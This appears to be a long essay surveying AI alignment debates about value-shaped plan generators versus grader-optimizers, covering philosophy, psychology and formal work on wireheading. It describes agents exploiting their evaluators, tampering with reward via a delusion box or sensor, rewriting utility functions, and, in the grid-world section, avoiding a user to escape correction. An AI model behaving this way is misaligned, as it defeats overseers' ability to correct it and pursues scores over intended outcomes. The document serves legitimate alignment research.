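Philosophers studied how commitments limit deliberation long before anyone applied the idea to AI alignment. Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that intentions not only cause actions but also create problems to solve and rule out options. Someone who has decided to drive to a conference on Tuesday has to work out where to park. If a friend asks to borrow the car that day, she doesn't weigh his convenience against the conference. Lending the car is incompatible with her plan, so she rules it out unless something makes her reconsider. Bratman called this a filter on admissible options.

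In 1988 Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack turned the idea into a design for an artificial agent. One part generates ways to carry out existing intentions, and another detects new opportunities. A filter then removes options that conflict with the agent's intentions, and the agent weighs only the remaining options. An override lets a conflicting option through if it seems important enough to justify reconsidering those intentions.

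A filter of this kind only passes or rejects a plan, so a plan gains nothing by passing with a wide margin. But the override, which lets some opportunities bypass the filter, is a crude evaluator. If the diamond agent reconsiders its plans whenever an opportunity promises more than 10,000 diamonds, quartz will get through when the agent wrongly scores it above that threshold. If nothing can trigger the override, the agent will keep running its press while the workshop burns. The filter is also only as good as the intentions behind it. If a burglar intends to rob a house on Tuesday, the filter will rule out honest work that conflicts with the robbery.

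John McDowell, writing in the late 1970s, described a different effect of values. On his view, a bribe gives a virtuous person no reason at all to be dishonest, rather than a reason that honesty outweighs, because her grasp of the situation has *silenced* the bribe as a consideration. Someone who is tempted by the money but resists has self-control, which McDowell, following Aristotle, distinguishes from virtue.

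The difference between outweighing a temptation and silencing it matters most when the temptation is very large. An agent that gives honesty a weight of 1,000 refuses a bribe worth 10 but accepts one worth 10,000. If honesty silences the bribe, the bribe counts for nothing, whatever its size. Similarly, an agent that had silenced scores from exploits would not be moved by an enormous one. The agent must still recognize the bribe, though. McDowell treats this recognition as something like perception, which can fail, so an agent that mistakes a bribe for a consulting fee would still give the payment its full weight.

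Bratman's and McDowell's theories explain how an agent could decline to weigh an option it has noticed. Bratman's driver hears her friend's request, and McDowell's virtuous person may be well aware of the money. Neither philosopher shows that values also keep bad options from coming to mind. Whether they do is a question for psychology.

### Which options come to mind

In a 2019 review, Jonathan Phillips, Adam Morris and Fiery Cushman concluded that the possible actions people consider by default are likely to occur and generally valuable. In an earlier experiment by Phillips and Cushman, people who had to judge quickly whether various acts were possible were more likely to call immoral acts impossible than those who had time to reflect. This is close to what Turner needs, because the immoral acts seem to have been missing from people's first idea of what someone could do.

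In 2021, Morris and colleagues ran nine experiments on how this happens, with nearly 4,000 people in the United States. Their basic method was to give options a value in one setting, then ask people to choose in another setting where that value was irrelevant. For example, someone might learn that March and June are worth a lot of money, then have to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet. The best answer is May, but the earlier payments make March and June more likely to come to mind.

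They found that people used stored values to propose a few candidates, then used the new criterion to choose among them. Using stored values takes little computation because it requires no prediction about the present case, but it can also keep a person from thinking of May.

These results support Turner's claim that values affect which options people think of, before any careful comparison. They also support his critics on another point, because those values summarize how well options did in the past and so carry forward any errors in the earlier evaluation, and people still evaluate the options they think of.

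Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab found in 2003 that comparing more options can be unhelpful when the first ones that come to mind are good. They showed handball players videos that froze during an attack and asked what the player with the ball should do. The options that came to mind first were generally better than later ones, and players who generated more options tended to make worse final choices. But the players knew the game, so the study doesn't show that first thoughts are reliable on a new kind of problem.

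### Telling shaping from grading

A critic can object that shaping a generator and grading its plans are two descriptions of the same thing. Take any probabilities with which an agent chooses plans, and any prior that gives each of those plans some chance. Then define

score(plan) = log(chosen probability / prior probability)

Multiplying the prior by exp(score) exactly recovers the agent's original probabilities. An observer who sees only the agent's choices can therefore always describe them as a prior multiplied by an evaluation, even if the agent contains no evaluator.

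Suppose two agents both choose gas 78% of the time, the press 22% of the time, and quartz three times in a million. The first draws three plans from the generator in the diffusion example and keeps the one its evaluator scores highest. Values have shaped the second agent's generator so that it produces plans with these probabilities directly, and the agent acts on any one of them. Their choices are identical. They stop being identical if both agents draw more candidates before acting:

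| Candidates drawn | Ranked agent chooses quartz | Value-shaped agent chooses quartz |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 in a million | 3 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 in a million |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 3 in a million |

An agent that ranks plans with an evaluator tends toward the plan the evaluator overrates most. An agent whose values shape which plans it thinks of may also think of that plan if it generates a million, but it has no tendency to choose it.

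A participant in a related discussion pointed out that a generator may favor certain plans because similar ones scored highly in the past, but that doesn't make it more likely to produce a plan just because the plan would score highly. An exploit that nobody has tried has no past success to make the generator more likely to produce it, whereas an evaluator that ranks it will give it a high score the first time it appears.

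This test also shows a drawback of pure shaping. The second agent gains nothing from drawing more plans, because it never uses the extra ones. An agent with a difficult problem to solve will want to benefit from thinking longer. Value-child could use the time to edit his plan, looking for one cause of distraction after another, but if he keeps each edit that raises his predicted amount of work, he is ranking again. Turner's short program for a diamond agent ranks edits in this way. Researchers should therefore vary the number of edits as well as the number of complete plans, and expect most capable agents to fall between the two columns.

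The test can also miss ranking that happens inside the generator. The Sokoban network outputs one move at a time but compares routes internally. Sampling its output repeatedly would not make it do more of this comparison, but giving it more time before a move might.

### Who shaped the generator

Shah mainly objects that considering two or three plans doesn't by itself make an agent safer. Those plans "are presumably not random", so anyone who relies on them has to explain how the agent generated them.

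Turner replied that values and plan generators develop together. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman judge plans differently, but they also think of different plans, because each has spent years learning about what they care about. An agent that cares about diamonds would have learned to generate plans about diamonds. An agent trained to seek high readings from its evaluator would have learned tricks for getting them, and might well suggest studying how the evaluator works. Turner therefore rejected the view that an agent consists of a generator and an evaluator that designers can swap independently.

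Shah agreed with most of this but thought it shifted the question to how the agent is trained. If past rewards explain why one generator is safer, then anyone arguing that it is safe has to specify which rewards the agent received and why they had the right effect. That seems correct. Turner's reply explains how a well-trained generator could avoid exploits, but not how designers would get one.

Shah's *almost-value-child* is a boy who learns to value challenges instead of hard work. He generates plans as Turner describes, so harder courses come to mind easily and he doesn't look for ways to fool anyone. But he may never think of dropping to a course he could pass, although his mother would want him to. A slightly wrong value can prevent someone from thinking of good plans as effectively as the right value prevents them from thinking of bad ones. Comparing more plans won't help the boy if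 he judges them by the same value.

Turner answers that values don't have to be exact. A student who cares slightly more about grades and one who cares slightly more about learning will probably both do well at school. He also imagines having a value that controls his decisions only when he sees a particular QR code, and expects that it would hardly change his life. Shah replies that designers should worry more about a value with the wrong target than about an incomplete one. If they mistake a photograph of diamonds for real diamonds and reward an agent for it, the agent may learn to think of plans for making photographs.

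Trained agents sometimes acquire the wrong targets. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach cheese in a maze, and during training the cheese was always near the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent often went to the corner anyway. This result shows that good behavior in training is weak evidence about which value is shaping an agent's plans, though it doesn't show how common such errors would be in a more capable system.

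Turner himself raised another problem, which affects agents with several values. Suppose a person who likes luxury also cares about other people. The liking for luxury produces a plan to buy a golden laptop, along with the thought that the purchase will help others by stimulating the economy. One value has shaped the plan to appeal to another, which in people is called motivated reasoning. A value-shaped generator can therefore produce adversarial inputs without an outside adversary. Turner expects the problem to disappear once an agent is intelligent enough for its values to be balanced in something like a bargain, but he gives no example of a system where this has happened.

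### Plausibility as an item on the rubric

Byrnes questioned whether the diffusion comparison describes anything other than grading. Perhaps the brain does optimize an evaluator's output, and one of the evaluator's criteria is that the plan be "in-distribution", meaning similar to plans the agent has experience with. A reply in the thread said this would require a good measure of similarity, which is hard to get.

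A rubric has to be right about every plan the agent scores, while a generator only has to keep strange plans rare. Suppose one plan in a million is an exploit and the similarity check catches 99.9% of them. An agent that searches a billion plans will find about 1,000 exploits, and about one will pass the check. An agent that draws three plans from the same generator has only a three in a million chance of drawing an exploit.

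But most of that gap comes from search breadth. If the second agent added the same check, its risk would fall to about three in a billion, so Byrnes's rubric is a useful addition to a cautious generator. Using the rubric in place of a cautious generator is dangerous, because a wide search will then find plans that the check wrongly classifies as ordinary.

### Situations that no value covers

A *wrapper-mind* is an agent in which a single fixed goal directs a general ability to solve problems. In *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (2022), the blogger nostalgebraist attacked this idea, arguing that human abilities are more like general tools that can serve many subgoals without a fixed goal directing them. Thane Ruthenis defended the idea later that year, arguing that context-bound values leave an agent without guidance where the agent most needs it.

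Ruthenis argues that if an agent is trained in so many different environments that it can't store a suitable habit for each, it must be able to make new habits as it goes. Training will favor a habit-maker whose habits earn reward, and the only way to ensure this in every environment is to direct the habit-maker toward whatever the reward is for. On this argument, the agent will end up with something close to an explicit goal that takes priority over its narrower values.

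The diamond agent would have trouble if a customer asked for diamonds grown in orbit, because rules like "If a seal leaks, replace it" would not help it plan for this. It would either think of no plan or work backward from a general goal of making diamonds, in which case it would need some way to tell which ideas serve that goal.

Charles Foster disagreed, arguing that a value that is active only in certain contexts can still trigger general problem-solving. For example, an agent might have a habit of looking for a way back to a familiar situation when it is in a strange one. It could use the new habits this produces and then carry on as before, without a permanent goal that ranks above the rest. Foster also objected that "enough" diversity could end up meaning whatever amount produces the predicted agent, which would make the conclusion true by definition. Turner added that a collection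 of values that does well in every training environment would also leave training with nothing to correct.

Ruthenis accepted that people aren't wrapper-minds, though he thinks each episode of deliberate problem-solving resembles one. He also expected training to miss its exact target. The maze agent is consistent with both views. It learned a shortcut instead of the goal, as Foster would expect, but Ruthenis would answer that putting the cheese in many more places would have removed the shortcut.

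Turner could also reply that a value can attach to a concept as broad as "diamond" and so become active in orbit as well as in the workshop. But as Foster noted, a value that influences decisions in one context won't necessarily do so in another where designers want it to. And if it does become active everywhere, it starts to look like the general goal Ruthenis predicted. An agent in an unfamiliar setting would still think of plans about diamonds first, but it would have little experience to help it judge which of them make sense. It would have to predict their results and compare them, or try something small and see what happened.

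## Whether an agent can coherently exploit its own evaluator

An agent planning its first diamond factory in orbit has to score plans unlike any it has seen, and its evaluator will score some of them wrongly. Turner thinks an agent that cares about diamonds would try to avoid those errors, because acting on them would leave it with fewer diamonds. His critics answer that a score can only be wrong by some standard, and that the agent may not share its designers' standard.

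### By whose standard a score is wrong

One standard for judging the evaluator's score is factual accuracy. If the evaluator predicts that a press will yield 400 diamonds and the press yields 150, the score was wrong regardless of what anyone wanted.

Another is the agent's considered values, meaning what it would still favor after learning more and thinking it over. Shah imagines an AI that values diamonds and finds a way to save energy that leaves slight impurities in the stones. The AI doesn't know how impure a stone can be before it stops being a diamond. If it goes ahead and later decides that the stones don't count, the score it gave the plan was wrong by its considered values, even though it predicted the impurities correctly.

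The designers' intentions are a separate standard again, and an agent can violate them without making any mistake of its own.

| What the agent does | Wrong about the facts? | Wrong by its considered values? | Wrong by the designers' intentions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants diamonds, buys quartz that it mistakes for diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wants diamonds, makes impure stones that it later rejects | No | Yes | Depends on the designers |
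| Wants any clear stone, buys quartz | No | No | Yes |
| Wants a high reading, tampers with the stone counter | No | No | Yes |

Careful reflection could help an agent that wants diamonds avoid its mistakes. It wouldn't stop an agent that wants clear stones or a high reading from pursuing them, because that agent gets what it wants.

### Asking where a search would lead

Charles Foster illustrated the case for reflection with an imaginary *stack trace*, a list showing which part of a program called which. To make a decision, his agent deliberates by listing every plan its generator can produce and choosing the one its evaluator rates highest. To find that plan, it runs the evaluator on each one, including adversarial inputs, and predicts what would happen if it carried out that plan.

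This agent never considers what would happen if it chose plans this way. Foster argued that if it did, it would predict that the search would return a plan that exploits its evaluator, so it would drop the method. He suggested that a future language model might work this out after reading an article on the optimizer's curse.

Turner's reflective agent avoids such searches for the same reason. For example, it wouldn't spend an afternoon imagining malicious superintelligences that might talk it into a worthless plan, because it predicts that doing so won't produce many diamonds. When someone objected that agents just have to live with the optimizer's curse, Turner replied that a small error is very different from the largest error an agent could find, and that an agent can avoid deliberately looking for the largest.

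Vivek Hebbar proposed a framework that makes this question more precise. The agent is loyal to an ideal utility function, a perfect measure of how good each outcome is, but can't compute it, so its evaluator is a rough approximation. The agent can use this evaluator to score the plan "search widely and do whatever my evaluator scores highest".

For example, suppose the agent's best ordinary plan is to grow 650 diamonds from gas. Judging by its past mistakes, it estimates that the winner of a search over all plans would have a 10% chance of being a real breakthrough worth 2,000 diamonds and a 90% chance of being an exploit worth nothing. The evaluator therefore scores the search at

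0.1 × 2,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 200

and the agent grows diamonds from gas. The winning plan might have scored 90,000, but the agent never sees that number, because it evaluates the search before running it.

Hebbar's framework also explains why an agent would improve its evaluator. If the current evaluator predicts that a replacement would approximate the ideal better, it gives the plan to switch a high score. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) offers some formal support for this. It proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that refines its values before acting does strictly better than one that doesn't. But the result doesn't show that an agent will notice when it has overrated a plan.

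Wei Dai doubted that the framework described him, though he found it tempting. He didn't know what his ideal utility function was, so he wasn't sure what it would mean to approximate it. He still believed that some ideas could fool him, because he had done things he later regretted and had seen other people do crazy things. He tried to improve his judgment by looking for patterns in these mistakes, thinking through ethical dilemmas and talking selectively to other people.

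Turner liked Hebbar's comment too, but he doesn't think people have a hidden ideal function behind their values. He thinks caring about diamonds gives an agent enough reason to avoid fooling itself.

### What the agent has to know about itself

The calculation protects the agent only if the agent's estimate of its own reliability is roughly right. If it thought the search had a 50% chance of finding a breakthrough when the true chance was 10%, it would score the search at 1,000 diamonds and run it, but would get 200 on average instead of 650.

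A flaw in the evaluator can also spoil the check. An agent that can't tell quartz from diamond might predict that a wide search would yield a truckload of quartz, count the quartz as 90,000 diamonds, and approve the search. To discover the flaw, the agent needs evidence that doesn't depend on the evaluator, such as a jeweler's count or a customer's complaint.

An agent may also have to reject an exploit without examining it. Suppose a plan contains an argument that would persuade the agent to do something disastrous. Reading the plan to check it would be enough to persuade the agent. People judge suspicious email attachments by the sender and file type, and delete them unopened. An agent could similarly refuse plans that come from a risky source or method. This works for dangers it can recognize without reading the plan, but not for an unfamiliar exploit that looks like an ordinary plan for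 a press.

Turner imagines Nate Soares objecting that an AI that keeps improving itself will get smarter, and that getting smarter looks a lot like considering more options, which would bring back the optimizer's curse. Turner answers that an agent that cares about diamonds doesn't want to become "smart" in a way that leads it to delude itself, for the same reason its designers don't want it to.

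The earlier models of search breadth can show what such an agent would choose. Suppose one plan in a million is an exploit that yields no diamonds but that the evaluator scores at a million. The evaluator's errors on all other plans follow an ordinary bell curve.

| Plans scored | Diamonds if none is an exploit | Chance of an exploit | Expected diamonds | Expected winning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
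| 3 | 460 | 3 in a million | 460 | about 520 |
| 1,000 | 629 | 1 in 1,000 | 628 | about 1,860 |
| 1,000,000 | 744 | 63% | 274 | about 630,000 |

If both know these figures, an agent that wants diamonds scores 1,000 plans, while an agent that wants a high score prefers to score a million. If the diamond agent later made exploits a thousand times rarer, it could score a million plans and expect about 743 diamonds. So becoming smarter needn't bring the curse back, provided the agent's judgment improves along with its ability to generate plans.

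The table also shows how much the outcome depends on the agent's knowledge. If the agent wrongly believed that exploits were already that rare, it would score a million plans and get 274 diamonds instead of 628. Turner's reply shows that the agent has the right incentive, but not that it can estimate a risk it may never have encountered. The imagined Soares adds that the AI still has to solve the alignment problem for its successors. Turner accepts this but expects the AI to have advantages that human designers lack.

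Wei Dai asked whether someone who keeps widening a search and improving the evaluator eventually becomes a grader-optimizer. Turner said no, because the person's aim hasn't changed. His test was whether the person would want the plan that their evaluator rates highest of all. A grader-optimizer would want exactly that plan, but this person wouldn't much want to be given it, except perhaps out of curiosity, and wouldn't want to carry it out.

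### Whether a grader-optimizer works against itself

One of Turner's defenders claimed that a grader-optimizer works against itself, so any agent should stop thinking this way once it reflects. Shah disagreed, and considered agents with and without *metacognition*, the ability to think about their own thinking.

An agent without metacognition could not judge its evaluator to be mistaken. Shah's example is AIXI, an idealized agent whose reward comes from outside. AIXI wants reward, and its search is a good way to get it. Shah saw no sense in which AIXI would serve its own interests better by giving up this search. Turner's defender conceded that he had claimed too much.

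An agent with metacognition can ask whether its evaluator is mistaken, but an agent with values can also ask whether its values are mistaken. The AI that was unsure about impure diamonds has to work out what it means by "diamond" before it can safely make its factories more efficient. Shah thought one could describe this as the AI defending its concept of a diamond against its own search for more efficient factories, much as a grader-optimizer might defend its evaluator.

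The defender thought the diamond agent would approach the problem differently. It might look for savings that don't involve purity. It might also accept stones that are 99.9% pure, but only after finding a way to commit itself never to lower the threshold further, so that a series of small concessions didn't lead it to make something else.

Shah also imagined a man, Bill, who wants to believe that he has made lots of diamonds. Bill could put electrodes in his brain to produce this belief, but he might worry that the person who felt the satisfaction would no longer be him. He would then study neuroscience and consciousness before going ahead. Bill is pursuing a coherent goal and checking his plan for errors, even though he isn't making diamonds.

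Whether a grader-optimizer would harden its evaluator in this way depends on what it wants from the evaluator. Turner's defender split the evaluator into a world model that predicts a plan's outcome and a part that scores the outcome. If the agent wants real outcomes that would score well, it has a reason to correct bad predictions, but it no longer fits the definition of a grader-optimizer. If it wants the plan itself to get a high score, it can benefit from a bad prediction. When the world model wrongly predicts that a cheap press will yield a billion diamonds, this agent has no reason to correct the error.

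A grader-optimizer might strengthen its evaluator if the evaluator gave high scores to plans for doing so. But at least one such plan would have to score higher than every trick the agent could find. If repairing the evaluator scores 1,000 and fooling it scores a million, the agent fools it. Shah agreed with this condition but didn't think it settled which kind of agent is safer, since designers might build an evaluator that meets it and might fail to instill good values in the other kind of agent.

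### Agents that control what they see

Ring and Orseau studied a version of this problem in 2011, a decade before Turner's essays. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, they imagined giving an idealized agent a *delusion box*, which can change what the agent observes. At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but the agent writes the box's program and can make it show anything.

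For an agent that wants reward, and whose reward arrives as part of what it observes, the best program is one that always shows the maximum reward of 1. Let p be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r the average reward it expects without using it. Trying the box is worth more than p. Ignoring it is worth less than p × r + (1 − p), even if the agent assumes that a world without a box would give it full reward. The agent therefore uses the box by the time

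p > 1/(2 − r)

If it expects an average reward of 0.5, it uses the box once it is at least 67% sure that the box exists.

Ring and Orseau argued that two other agents would also use the delusion box. One has a goal defined by what it observes, so it would show itself the goal being met. The other aims to predict its observations correctly, so it would show itself something predictable. An agent that aims to learn would not use the box, because a program it wrote can't teach it much about the world outside. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds the condition that the box can't generate truly random observations. These arguments are about ideal agents, and *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that they aren't complete proofs.

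Ring and Orseau observe that an agent using the box is, from its own perspective, "just doing its job". The designers wanted the reward to track something in the world, but the agent's utility function depends only on the reward it observes. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) therefore uses separate symbols for the reward a human principal assigns to the true situation and the reward that reaches the agent. If the agent fixes its sensor to report 1, only the reward that reaches it changes.

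### Judging the future by present goals

An agent might also rewrite the evaluator. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface that lets it type a certain command, instead of a move, to change its utility function to one that always returns 1. The paper showed that the program's choice depends on which utility function it uses to judge the future and on whether it predicts how the change would affect its play.

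Suppose each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, so the highest possible total is 10. The program would score 5 by the original utility function if it played honestly. After the change, it would have no reason to play well and would score only 1 by the original function.

| Agent | Judges the future by | Predicts its changed behavior? | Value of honest play | Value of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
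| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have then | makes no difference | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | its present utility function | no | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | its present utility function | yes | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites itself, and the ignorant agent may damage itself by accident because it is indifferent to self-modification. Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will only make changes that leave its behavior just as good by its original utility function. This is close to Turner's argument that a reflective agent avoids fooling itself, but with explicit assumptions. The main one is that the agent already knows how each action would modify it.

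Daniel Dewey's 2011 design allows for an agent that is still learning what to value. As *Value learners & wireheading* explains, the agent has several possible utility functions and a rule for updating their probabilities. It scores each possible future with the probabilities it would hold if that future came about. If h is a complete history of what the agent does and observes, its value is

the sum, over every utility function U, of P(U given h) × U(h)

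The rule for interpreting evidence is fixed from the start, so the agent can change its mind about diamonds without changing the rule. But if the rule is badly chosen, the agent may have a reason to influence the evidence. For example, it might pester a customer until she says that quartz will do, because quartz is easier to get.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, compared several designs in a small grid world. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. Passing a user corrects it, and the agent can also change it by stepping on certain squares. The designs lead to quite different behavior:

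- An ordinary reward-seeking agent changes the reward function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.
- An agent that judges the future by its present reward function, and foresees that a correction would change its behavior, avoids the user and collects rocks.
- An agent that judges the future the same way, but plans as if it would never change its goals, doesn't avoid the user. It gets corrected and collects diamonds.
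- An agent that is trying to learn the intended reward function, and knows that the user is trustworthy, goes to the user as soon as possible.

The agent that avoids the user is the most awkward case for Turner's side. It never deceives itself, and it protects its evaluator as a reflective agent should. But the evaluator is wrong by the designers' standard, and the same protection that prevents self-deception also prevents them from correcting it. In the grid world, planning as if its goals would never change solves this problem, but only because the agent ignores the fact that they could change.

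### Errors that these designs leave

An agent that judges the future by its present goals loses the incentive to rewrite its evaluator, but it may still have an incentive to feed the evaluator false information. The chess program might leave its utility function alone and alter the chessboard program to report a win. In another version of the grid world, the agent can do the equivalent of taping pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, and the reward function counts the pictures as diamonds.

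Bill Hibbard proposed scoring the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that has taped a picture of a diamond to its lens still knows that there is no diamond behind it. Everitt and colleagues show that this remedy can remove the incentive to tamper, but the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent can earn reward by forming beliefs that the reward function misinterprets. The agent's observations must also sometimes reveal whether it has done the task. Designers still have to specify a good reward function, and the remedy doesn't help with that.

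Theorems about self-modification don't protect an agent from acting on false beliefs. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair. He hasn't tampered with anything or pursued a false reward. An agent whose goal is to acquire diamonds makes the same kind of mistake if it buys quartz because it believes quartz is diamond, and it can do so while satisfying every one of those theorems.

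Such an agent might even make its errors harder to find. To correct its world model, it sometimes has to try actions that look worse than the best one it knows. Everitt and colleagues warned in 2016 that this kind of exploration usually lowers expected utility, so a realistic agent might modify itself to stop exploring. If its calculation of expected utility rests on a false belief, the agent would then have removed its best chance of discovering the error.

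### Three ways to fail to make a million dollars

Suppose designers want an agent to earn a million dollars, and it invests its money in a scheme that it wrongly expects to succeed. This error is accidental, because the agent would have chosen differently if it had known the scheme would fail. It has failed by its own standards as well as the designers'.

Suppose an agent considers altering its bank statement to show a million dollars. If it wants money, it rejects the plan because its world model predicts that it will still be poor afterward. If it wants a high figure on the statement, it accepts the plan. In that case the agent is deliberately pursuing a score, and it succeeds even though its designers don't get what they wanted.

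A commenter on one of Turner's essays raised a harder case, in which the agent prints counterfeit money. If training left the agent valuing counterfeit bills as much as real ones, it will think it has found a clever way to get rich. It has an aim the designers didn't want, and it too has succeeded by its own standards, without deceiving itself or seeking a score. The commenter described the result as a problem for the humans, not the agent.

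The reply was that the agent is unlikely to think of such a plan, because training would have rewarded steps that lead to real money, and printing counterfeit bills takes different steps. The commenter expected a creative agent to think of it anyway, since an agent that can plan a printing business can already do most of what planning a counterfeiting one requires. Both could be right about different agents. A generator that rarely proposes unfamiliar plans will seldom propose counterfeiting, but one that can solve very novel problems probably could.

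It can be hard to tell from behavior which failure has occurred. Shah described an agent that hacks its own brain so that it seems to see diamonds everywhere. The agent might want a high evaluation, or it might have learned to value the sight of diamonds because it was rewarded when it saw them. Telling the agent what it did wrong would help only if the failure was accidental.

An agent's accidental error can also become an unwanted aim if its designers use the same faulty test and keep rewarding it for buying quartz until it values clear stones in general. The agent would have corrected the error if someone had pointed it out before its values changed. Afterward, buying quartz fits its values, and a reflective agent would protect those values.
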